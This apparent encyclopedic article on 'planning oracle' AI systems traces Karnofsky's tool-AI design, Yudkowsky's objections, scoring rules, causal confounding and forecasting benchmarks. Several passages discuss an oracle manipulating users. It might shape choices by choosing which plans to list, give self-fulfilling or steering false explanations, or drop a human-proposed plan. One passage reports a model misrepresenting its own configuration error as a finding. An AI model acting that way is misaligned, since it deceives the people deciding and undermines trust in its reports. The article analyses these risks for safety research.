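# Oracle AI systems that recommend plans with estimated consequences: design and risks

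## What a planning oracle is and what parts it has

A planning oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that recommends one or more plans when asked for help with a goal, and estimates what each would require, achieve and put at risk. It does not carry out the plans itself. The user, who may be a person or an organization, reads the report, decides what to do and bears the result. The idea developed in a debate about how people might benefit from very capable AI without letting it act unsupervised, and researchers still disagree about whether an AI that only advises is safer than one that acts. People also commonly use the general-purpose models of 2026 as planning oracles when they ask what they should do next.

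Suppose a town asks such a system how to cut flood damage and gets three plans back, with money in millions:

| Plan | Cost | Expected damage avoided | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a levee | 12 | 30 | 5% |
| Install pumps | 6 | 15 | 10% |
| Buy out exposed houses | 20 | 34 | 1% |

Each row gives the oracle's estimates of one plan's consequences. The damage figures are averages that already account for the risk of failure, so subtracting another 5% from the levee's 30 million would count that risk twice. Each estimate is a conditional forecast of what would happen if the town adopted that plan. If the town builds only the levee, it will never learn whether the pumps would have failed.

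### Questions, plans and actions

The wider category is Oracle AI, a name that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. (The word has an older and unrelated meaning in computability theory, as a commenter on GreaterWrong's *Oracle* complained: there an oracle is a black box that instantly solves some mathematical problem, even one no computer could solve.)

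Many oracles in Bostrom's sense would never make plans. A system that answers only factual questions, such as how high the river rose in a given year, just has to be right about the world. To recommend a flood plan, it also needs a standard for which outcomes are better, and it has to come up with options that the question did not list. In the taxonomy on LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page, a Predictor turns a body of data into probabilities for future data, a Question-Answerer responds to a particular question, and an Advisor works out what people ought to do. A planning oracle is an Advisor. The page acknowledges that a Question-Answerer can be hard to tell from an Advisor. "Which flood plan would leave the town with the least damage by 2040?" is phrased as a factual question, but answering it requires comparing plans.

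Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 15*, distinguishes oracles from two kinds of system that act. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range objectives on its own. The closest of these to a planning oracle is a genie with a preview function, which describes what it is about to do before doing it. Its description might match the oracle's report word for word, but the genie then carries out the plan itself.

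### Karnofsky's "Google Maps" program

Most later discussion goes back to a design by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In May 2011 he discussed the idea by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and the two then debated it by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky started from the idea that if a computer could calculate how the world would look after different possible actions, its designers could have it report the answer and do nothing more.

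His earliest version, three days after the call, was a two-line program that took some data and a hypothetical action, predicted the result, and printed it. The user still had to think of the action. Two days later he compared a fuller design to Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. The user states a destination and gets directions along with a picture of the route. If the route goes the wrong way, the user adds a constraint and gets new directions.

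On 18 May he wrote the program out. In simplified notation it runs:

```
score = rule built from the user's request
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    value = score(outcome)
    if value is the highest so far: remember this action
report(remembered action)
```

The first line turns the request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how well it serves the user's goal. Karnofsky assumed that this step needed only an ordinary human ability to understand what a speaker wants. The loop then goes through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each action, the prediction function estimates what would happen, using a fixed store of data larger than any human could process. Karnofsky thought this was the only function that had to outperform existing people and computers. The next two lines score the predicted outcome and keep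 the action if it scores higher than every earlier one. Finally, the program displays the highest-scoring action through an interface like Google Maps, which breaks the action into its components and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

If the program scores the town's three plans by damage avoided minus cost, the levee gets 18 million, the pumps 9 million and the buyouts 14 million. The program keeps only the highest-scoring plan, so it reports the levee and the town never sees the other two. The loop also assigns a single outcome to each action, whereas the town's table includes a chance of failure. Keeping a shortlist and replacing the single outcome with probabilities are small changes to the code, but they matter a good deal to someone who has to choose a plan.

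A year later, Karnofsky (2012) used the same design in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to distinguish a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it in most software, so he thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI.

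In 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of the design as a form of oracle. By 2012 he wanted to keep "tool" and "oracle" separate, because the writing he had seen on Oracle AI described a system with goals of its own, either locked in a box or carefully built to "wish" to answer helpfully. His tool would have no driving goal. The term "planning oracle" covers systems with and without such goals, because it refers only to what the system returns and who acts. Bostrom's "oracle" is equally broad. According to Grace's summary, it could be a tool that is not agent-like or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

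Tallinn raised two challenges to the boundary. The first was that a powerful system might seize more hardware or run experiments while working out the answer to a hard question, which would be action even though its final output was only text. Karnofsky replied in the essay that a tool takes its data as given, perhaps with a few safe, predetermined ways of fetching more. If further data would help, the tool reports this and recommends how to collect them.

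Tallinn also argued that a trivial "master" program could undo the restriction by asking the oracle for the best next step, performing it, and asking again. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably right but doubted that a program sending packets of data could accomplish as much as a well-funded person. If Tallinn is right, what makes a system a planning oracle is how people use it, and an agent could use the same predictor and search.

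### The four parts Yudkowsky found unexplained

The term "planning Oracle" comes from *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), which refers to "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", meaning ones that do not rewrite their own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, objected that Karnofsky's few lines named functions without explaining how they would do the hard work. He counted four "magical" components, using the word as a term of art for a part whose workings nobody has yet specified.

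One part is understanding what the user wants. Requests leave most of a goal unstated. In the comments below his reply, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that does not represent the music as valuable may describe the two plans as having the same effect. A town that asks about flood damage probably also cares whether the buyouts would empty a neighbourhood, but may not think to mention it.

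Tallinn was worried about the model that predicts consequences. It has to predict the results of actions that nobody has tried, and Karnofsky's code doesn't specify exactly what it should predict. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the 2012 essay, asked whether the function forecasts what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it. These can differ because publishing a recommendation to buy out the exposed houses, for example, might change their prices before the council has voted.

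A planning oracle also needs a way to search for plans. Karnofsky's loop tries every possible action, which no computer can do for an open-ended goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route either. A standard method for such problems, A* search, extends the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. A faster variant guarantees only a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest.

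Yudkowsky's other example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, but by his account researchers took about thirty years to establish that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some need all 20. An oracle that can perfectly forecast the result of any plan it examines must still search for good plans. The plan it recommends therefore depends on both the user's goal and the kinds of plan its search reaches easily.

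The last component explains the result. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but a full explanation of the move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. A usable explanation has to leave out nearly all of that, and Karnofsky's code contains no standard for what to keep. Yudkowsky considered some possible standards. One is to pick the explanation that makes the user's beliefs most accurate, but a report can meet that standard by making itself true. In an example he took from a commenter, the oracle tells a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair brings it about. Another is to pick the explanation that leads to the best outcome, but that standard permits a falsehood that steers the user towards a good plan.

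Karnofsky replied that the explaining step could be a fixed procedure without a goal. He said developers have repeatedly built interfaces that let people understand programs whose internal calculations they could never read. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for more complex systems and cited the winner of Netflix's prize for film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and it is hard to work out why it recommended any particular film.

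A language model, which neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky had in mind, uses one trained network to write the plan, the estimates and the explanation as a single text, so there is no separate printing step to hold fixed. On this point, Karnofsky's defence does not fit the systems people now use for advice, and Yudkowsky's question about what purpose the explanation serves becomes a question about how the model is trained.

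### The reward, and how to score a forecast

A present-day planning oracle needs a reward, which Karnofsky's program lacks because it involves no training. During reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model's answers therefore depend heavily on what the grader looks at.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an effort to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in relationship advice. Researchers built synthetic scenarios based on the ways users push back, had the Claude model write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses followed the company's written account of how Claude should behave. These grades assessed the adviser's conduct. Because the people in the scenarios were invented,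 there was no later outcome to check the advice against.

When an oracle states probabilities and the outcomes later become known, designers can use a more exact reward. The basic test is calibration, which measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance will happen. Calibration is a weak test on its own. If one pump system in ten fails, an oracle that gives every system a 10% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a sound design from a bad one.

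The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, asks for more. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for failure and 0 for no failure, and lower is better. Say the oracle believes that the town's pumps have a 10% chance of failing. If it reports 10%, it will score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 should the pumps fail and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 should they hold. By its own lights it can expect

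0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

If it reports 2% instead, to make the pumps look better, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.9604 + 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.0964, which is worse. Overstating the risk also worsens the expected score, which is 0.13 for a report of 30%. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

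The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. It also gives better scores to forecasters who know more. An oracle that could correctly give 2% to the sounder half of pump systems and 18% to the rest would average about 0.084, which is better than the 0.09 for an oracle that always gives 10%.

The argument for honesty assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. That assumption is doubtful for a planning oracle, because its report helps determine whether anyone installs the pumps.

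### The user who decides

In Karnofsky's code, the user appears only as a source of input. What happens afterwards depends on the user's decision rule, which is how the user turns the report into a choice. If the town picks the plan whose avoided damage most exceeds its cost, it builds the levee. If it has a budget of 10 million, it can afford only the pumps. If the council fears a failure more than anything else, it buys out the houses. All three choices are consistent with the same table, even if every number in it is exactly right.

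General AI models already have many users of this kind. In a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, which it defined as asking what one specifically should do in one's own life. About three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or money. The 6% includes conversations where the answer had no figures like the town's. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance among its leading uses, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives OpenAI's worldwide figure for that broad category as 28.8%. Among the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week and 12% never did.

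The same products also carry out tasks, so people often use them as both oracle and agent in a single conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports early results from a Stanford University group that studied Claude conversations from April and May. In over half of the conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when seeking professional guidance, especially on legal and financial questions. The person set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and people usually adapted what Claude produced before using it, though they differed in how much of it they understood.

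## From a request to plans with numbers attached

A town that asks how to cut flood damage hasn't said who should pay, which houses matter most, or whether the next village may flood more as a result. A planning oracle has to fill these gaps before it can rank any plans. It also has to find the plans and estimate their consequences in numbers, and each of these steps can go wrong even when the others work.

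### What the request leaves out

Suppose the oracle scores plans by the damage they avoid in the town, minus their cost, and compares two positions for a levee. A levee along the riverbank costs 12 million and avoids 30 million of damage, so it scores 18. A levee set further back, which leaves the river room to spread, costs 14 million and avoids the same damage, so it scores 16. The riverbank levee would also push high water onto a village across the river, causing 5 million of damage there. The score doesn't count damage to the village, so the oracle ranks the riverbank levee first. If the score did count it, that levee would score 13 and rank second.

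The report can then omit the village too. No report can list everything the system predicted, and a natural way to shorten it is to keep only the effects that changed the score. The damage across the river didn't change the score, so the council receives a plan that harms the village and a list of consequences that leaves out the harm. Karnofsky expected users to fix a bad plan the way a driver fixes a bad route, by adding a constraint and asking again, but this works only if users can see what is wrong with the plan.

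One fix is to make the oracle list every large effect it predicts, including those that don't change the score. The list would then include the effect on the village, provided that the predictive model covers the far bank. But a levee changes many things, and deciding which changes count as large requires some idea of what people care about, so the original difficulty remains in a milder form.

The oracle can also misread what the request does mention. The despairing patient in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* had asked how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. Death meets that request, since it ends the disease and costs nothing. The patient left out survival because no human adviser would need to be told. A current language model would rarely need to be told either, having learned from so much human writing. The village is a more likely kind of omission, and the oracle would do best to ask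 about it, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the council meant to include it.

A plan can score well on a measure without improving the outcome the measure stands for. If the score uses insurance claims to measure flood damage, a plan that makes insurance unaffordable will score well because people without insurance can't file claims.

### Why the search shapes the plan

The faster kind of route search that Yudkowsky mentioned, weighted A*, can miss the best route. Ordinary A* ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Weighted A* multiplies that estimate by a number greater than one, so the search favours places that look close to the destination.

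A driver has two possible routes. One reaches a bridge after 6 minutes and needs 4 more from there, and the other reaches a ring road after 9 minutes and needs 3 more. The software correctly estimates 4 minutes remaining from the bridge, but its estimate of 2 minutes from the ring road is 1 minute too low. Plain A* compares 6 + 4 = 10 with 9 + 2 = 11, tries the bridge, and finds the 10-minute route. A weight of 2 doubles the estimates, so the search compares 6 + 8 = 14 with 9 + 4 = 13 and tries the ring road instead. It finds the 12-minute route and stops, because 12 is lower than the bridge's score of 14.

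The driver loses two minutes even though the software has the exact length of every road. If the estimates never exceed the true time remaining, a weight of 2 guarantees a route no more than twice as long as the best one. Most planning problems lack even that guarantee. For Rubik's Cube, there is no perfect way to measure how far one position is from another, and by Yudkowsky's account, finding the shortest solution for every position was still infeasible in 2012.

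He also pointed out that people found 20-move solutions by inventing a new program, not by thinking hard about a cube. He argued that an oracle that plans better than people would therefore have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is considerably more than Karnofsky described in his short loop.

The plans a planner returns also depend on what its algorithm "finds easy to invent", in Yudkowsky's phrase. For a language model, those are probably the plans that appear most often in its training text. For a town that floods, these are levees, pumps and buyouts. Paying farmers upstream to let their fields flood might work better than all three, but if the search never produces that plan, the town council can't tell from the report that a better option is missing, even though the estimates for the other plans could all be correct.

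Some evidence suggests that current models do search narrowly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do themselves. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard on average. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

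Epoch had run an earlier round in October with 11 tasks in five areas. Each model got about the same background as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the models could generate promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments someone could carry out. This is an awkward weakness for a planning oracle, because its users need plans they can carry out. But people don't usually stop at one attempt, and a council that sends a plan back with comments may get a better one.

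More computing time doesn't necessarily widen the search. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU hours and asked for a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models spent time rerunning nearly identical trials, which can make a useless method look good by chance and so adds to the tendency of top-ranked options to disappoint.

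This test covered only one invention, and the models faced obstacles besides originality. Newer models that had probably seen the published technique during training still didn't fully match it. When a model seems to have failed to think of a good plan, it may sometimes have thought of one but carried it out too poorly for the results to show that it was good.

### Choosing which plans to show

The oracle may search widely, but the user sees only a short list, and which plans are on it can change the user's choice even when every figure is correct. Suppose the council picks the middle-priced option, as many buyers do. If the oracle shows pumps for 6 million, a levee for 12 million and buyouts for 20 million, the council will build the levee. If the oracle leaves out the pumps and adds a reservoir for 40 million, the council will buy out the houses.

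Even a careful council's decision can depend on which plans the oracle lists. If the council's rule is to take the plan least likely to fail, it will choose the buyouts if they are listed and the levee otherwise. If it has only 10 million to spend and the oracle omits the pumps, it will conclude that it can't afford any protection. Whoever sets the rule for the list therefore has some control over the decision, without having to say anything false. An oracle whose reward depends on what users choose could learn to use that control even if nobody intended it to.

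No list of plans is neutral, but some rules for choosing what to show are easier to defend than others. Karnofsky's program displays only the plan with the highest score, so the council can only accept it or start again. Showing the three highest-scoring plans may produce three slightly different levees. Another rule drops a plan only if some other plan is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three of the town's original plans pass this test, because the pumps are cheapest, the buyouts avoid the most damage, and the levee costs less than the buyouts and avoids more damage than the pumps. This rule leaves the trade-off between cost and safety to the council, but with ten measures instead of two, almost every plan stays on the list and somebody has to shorten it again.

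The list should also allow for plans that people propose. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. If the town's engineer submits a fourth plan and asks the oracle to rank it with the rest, the same preference could lead the oracle to drop it from the list.

### Four ways to estimate a consequence

A simulation works out what will happen from rules about how a system behaves. For the levee, engineers would enter the shape of the ground, the flow of the river and the height of the wall, and calculate where the water goes. This works even for a levee unlike any that exists, so simulation is very useful for new plans. But it requires good measurements and rules that cover everything important. A model of water flow alone would not include the effect of a council putting off repairs.

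When nobody can write down the rules of a process, a program can learn to imitate it from records. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on logs from 497,056 machine-learning programs to predict what a program will print, including error messages and the final score, without running it. On 1,700 new programs, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time. A much larger general model that was simply given the question matched it 41.1% of the time, and copying the output of the most similar past program matched it 28.0% of the time.

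Although the general model was better at predicting what would happen, copying the nearest past program was better at predicting the final score. Copying came within 5% of the true score in 55.6% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the general model. The trained simulator beat both methods on both measures, but it was tested on new programs from the same 17 tasks as its training data.

Ko and colleagues deal with unreliable predictions by running the program for real whenever the simulator's confidence is low or the predicted score is a new best. A town can't build a levee just to test the plan, but it can sometimes test part of the plan, for example by drilling into the ground where the levee would stand.

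A base rate replaces a simulation's rules with a count of similar cases. If 5 out of 100 comparable levees failed within thirty years, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. The count reflects the effects of late repairs and everything else the simulation left out. The estimate depends on having enough records and choosing cases that are similar in the respects that matter.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, show how easily that choice can fail. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings in AI research, each recording a change to a system and the measured gain. One of their methods predicts the effect of an untried change by averaging the results of the most similar past changes. With records from the same setting, this method ranked new changes better than a language model that had no records in four of the five settings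 they tested. With records only from other settings, it did worse than the language model in all five.

One of those settings involved Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training. The averaging method predicted a gain of 0.018 on the study's measure because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But this system already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. The language model had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035. A town that already has good pumps could get similarly bad advice from a method that averages the records of towns that had none.

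The language model in that comparison used direct judgement, meaning that it received a description of the system and the proposed change and returned a number. This needs no special data and is probably what most people get when they ask a chatbot about a plan. It is also the hardest kind of estimate to inspect, because there is no calculation to check. Giving the model past records made its estimates much better, raising the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains in five settings from 0.506 to 0.774, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

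Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest model without them. Records also helped much more than extra reasoning. Raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while giving it records at the lowest level raised the correlation to 0.892. This evidence suggests that a town would gain more from giving its oracle the histories of other flood schemes than from having it reason for longer.

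Predictions can be ranked well even when their values are inaccurate. In one of the settings, adding records from elsewhere improved the order of the predictions but slightly increased their average error. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants to know which experiment to run next, but a council comparing 30 million of benefit with 12 million of cost needs to know the size of the effect.

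The remaining method divides the question into causes and estimates each one separately. Suppose heavy rain alone floods the town in 1% of years and the river floods it in another 2%. The chance of at least one serious flood in thirty years is then

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%.

If the levee cuts the chance of a river flood from 2% a year to about 0.17% (a 5% chance that the levee fails over thirty years), the total chance of flooding falls to 1.17% a year, or about 30% over thirty years. The town can get the rain figure from weather records, the levee's strength from a simulation, and the likelihood of proper maintenance from someone's judgement. If new measurements change the river figure, only that figure needs replacing.

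The accuracy of such a model depends on its list of causes and the connections between them. Adding the rain and river figures assumes that the two kinds of flood happen in different years. If they usually come in the same storms, the sum counts some floods twice. The model also omits the houses that developers may build behind the new levee, which would make a later levee failure more expensive.

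### Why towns with levees flood more

Base rates have a further problem that more data won't fix. Towns build levees where the river is dangerous, so the towns with levees may well be the ones that flood most.

Imagine records for 1,000 towns over thirty years. Half are on exposed ground and half on sheltered ground, and the levee halves the risk in both places:

| Ground | Levee | Towns | Seriously flooded | Share |
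|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Yes | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Exposed | No | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Sheltered | Yes | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Sheltered | No | 450 | 36 | 8% |

Of the 500 towns with levees, 137 (27.4%) flooded, compared with 66 (13.2%) of the 500 without. An oracle that only compares these two groups will report that levees double the risk of flooding.

The figure of 27.4% is P(flood | levee), the frequency of floods among towns that happen to have a levee. What the council needs is P(flood | do(levee)), the probability of a flood if somebody makes a town build one. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both quantities are averages of the same two risks, 30% on exposed ground and 4% on sheltered ground, but with different weights. Nine-tenths of the towns that chose levees are exposed, and only half of all towns are:

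P(flood | levee) = 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 4% = 27.4%

P(flood | do(levee)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17%

The same correction for towns without levees gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 8% = 34%. Levees halve the risk, as they should. Statisticians call exposure a confounder here, because it affects both the choice of plan and the outcome. If *z* stands for the confounder, the general formula is

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | a, z) P(z),

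where the sum runs over every value of *z*.

Even 17% is the wrong number for a town that knows it is on exposed ground, where the chance of a serious flood is 60% without a levee and 30% with one. If a serious flood costs 100 million, and we count only the first such flood, the levee avoids 30 million of damage on average. The uncorrected comparison would imply that the levee adds 14 million of damage.

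The correction works only if the oracle knows about the confounder and has data on it, which here means records of which towns are exposed. It also requires some exposed towns without levees. There are 50 here, and if there were none, the 60% figure would have to come from another source, such as a simulation. Correcting for something the levee itself affects is also a mistake. The number of houses behind a levee is partly a result of building it, so comparing only towns with equal numbers of houses will hide part of the levee's effect.

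The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected largely avoid this problem, because within each setting every trial starts from the same reference system and the experimenter makes the change. The Muon prediction failed instead because the effect itself was different in the new setting. Records of what towns, firms or patients chose to do can have both problems. A language model learns mostly from accounts of such choices, so it could easily learn to associate levees with floods.

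### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Confounding can also affect a forecast about a single town, even one that uses no historical records. The clearest case is a decision market, an idea associated with the economist Robin Hanson. Traders bet on what will happen under each option, and the decision-maker looks at the prices before choosing. For the levee, one contract might pay a dollar if the town builds the levee and then floods within thirty years. If the town doesn't build, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. A second contract would pay a dollar if the town doesn't build and then floods within thirty years, with trades cancelled if it does build.

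Suppose the council has commissioned a private survey of the ground and will build the levee only if the survey shows that the town is exposed. The traders haven't seen the results and consider exposed and sheltered ground equally likely. But they know that the first contract will count only if the council builds, which it will do only if the ground is exposed, so they price that contract at 30 cents. The second contract will count only if the ground is sheltered, so they price it at 8 cents.

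Both prices are correct forecasts, but anyone who reads them as the effects of the two options will conclude that the levee raises the risk from 8% to 30%. On exposed ground, it cuts the risk from 60% to 30%. The prices are misleading when read this way because they also reflect what the council's decision reveals about the town.

Publishing the survey before trading closes would solve this problem. A more general solution is to make the decision by lottery in a small share of cases and cancel all the bets in the others. The result of a lottery doesn't depend on the ground, so the prices then measure the effect of the levee. But the town must follow the lottery even when it picks the worse plan, which is hard to promise for a 12 million levee. If the council promised to follow only the prices, its private survey could no longer affect the choice, but traders might still expect new information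 to change both the final prices and the decision.

When a user asks a planning oracle, "What will happen if we build the levee?", the question could be about what building the levee would cause, or about what to expect if we learn that the council has built it. A council that builds a levee is probably already worried about flooding, so an answer to the second question could mix the levee's effects with those of whatever caused the worry. This problem is separate from people reacting to the forecast, since it would arise even if nobody read the answer for thirty years. The designers have to specify that "if we build" means an intervention, and then check that the oracle's estimation method treats it as one.

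### What a usable estimate states

The levee's 30 million of avoided damage is an average of very different outcomes. In the simple model above, the levee has a 30% chance of preventing a flood that would cost 100 million. In the other 70% of cases it prevents nothing, either because no flood comes or because one comes anyway. After paying for the levee, the town ends up either 88 million better off or 12 million worse off. The 18 million in the original ranking is the average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities.

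A range is therefore more useful than a single figure, and an oracle that gives a single figure should make clear which kind it is. Wang and colleagues ask their models for the median gain, the value that results are equally likely to fall above or below. That is sensible for experiments whose results cluster around a typical value, but the median saving from the levee is zero, so an oracle that reported medians would make the levee look worthless.

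The range should include outcomes that are unlikely but very bad. A levee that fails suddenly may do more harm than a slow flood would have done with no levee. An estimated 5% chance of failure is of little use to the council unless the oracle also estimates how much harm a failure would do and whether people would have time to leave.

Avoided damage is always measured relative to another plan, which the estimate should name. Compared with doing nothing, the levee avoids 30 million in damage and costs 12 million. If the town would otherwise install pumps, the levee avoids another 15 million for another 6 million, which still looks worthwhile. Buyouts avoid only 4 million more than the levee and cost 8 million more, so they make sense only if the council cares a good deal about their lower chance of failure.

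The time horizon can reverse the recommendation. The levee is a good investment over thirty years but not over five. With the same yearly risks, over five years it cuts the chance of a flood from about 14% to about 6% and avoids roughly 8 million of damage, which is less than it costs. Two councils could read the same forecast and disagree, without either making a mistake, because one plans only as far as the next election and the other plans for generations.

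The oracle should also list its assumptions, starting with those that would change the choice if they were false. For the levee, these include the river's yearly flood risk, the quality of maintenance, and a ban on new houses behind the wall. It helps to say how each number was produced, because a measured figure and a guess look the same in a table. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra set an output length limit that was too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who knew the limit could have spotted the mistake.

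## How accurate and well calibrated current models are

An estimate with a stated baseline, time horizon and full list of assumptions can still be wrong. How often current models make such errors depends heavily on what they are forecasting. Their record is best on world events, which researchers have also tested most. Forecasts of the effects of actions matter more to someone choosing a plan, but researchers have tested these less, and the results are more uneven.

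### World events

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which professional forecasters and programs built by developers ("bots") answer the same questions. In spring 2026 these included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, and scores the teams against each other. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores since 2024:

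| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals clearly beat the bots in three of the first four seasons. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the professionals' summer lead more than 90% of the time, though this doesn't show that the teams are equal. For spring, Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions, so either side could be somewhat better. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

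The best bots are also more elaborate than a chatbot. According to its developer, the winner of the spring tournament searches the news and runs several research processes before it forecasts, then combines the results of several runs. Metaculus enters simpler bots of its own, which give a language model a news summary and a standard prompt. Only one of these finished in the spring top twenty, and none made the top ten. A user who asks a chatbot about the future is probably getting something closer to these simpler bots than to the best ones.

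The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from another test. By July, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

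Another weakness of the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price and could do well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. By 11 August, 442 of them had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

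Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the questions used. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It notes that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require little more than a sports database, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. A town choosing a flood plan is in much the same position as those clients, with no market price for the effect of its levee.

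### Why forecasting events is not enough

A forecaster can be excellent at predicting events and know nothing about what an action would change. Take a town on exposed ground, where the chance of a serious flood over thirty years is 60% without a levee and 30% with one, and suppose the council is equally likely to build or not. An oracle that knows all this gives the chance of a flood as

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%.

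Another oracle wrongly assumes that the chance is 45% with or without levees, so it also forecasts 45%. Across a thousand such towns, both oracles would be perfectly calibrated and get identical Brier scores, but only the first could help a council decide about levees.

Testing the forecasts after the councils have decided would expose this mistake, because towns that built levees would flood less often than the second oracle predicted. The test would still miss confounding, because an oracle that repeated the raw flood rates from the records of 1,000 towns, 27.4% with a levee and 13.2% without, would be perfectly calibrated for both groups even though levees halve the risk.

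Some forecasting habits that work for events may also be less useful for plans. Metaculus's standard prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly. That is sound advice for predicting whether a company will file paperwork by March. But a plan is meant to change the status quo, so a model that follows this advice could underrate every plan it assesses.

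Real events usually can't settle forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), because we can't observe the same situation both with and without X. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) therefore uses a simulated world, where researchers can save a copy, change one thing, run both versions and compare the results.

### Simulated worlds and interventions

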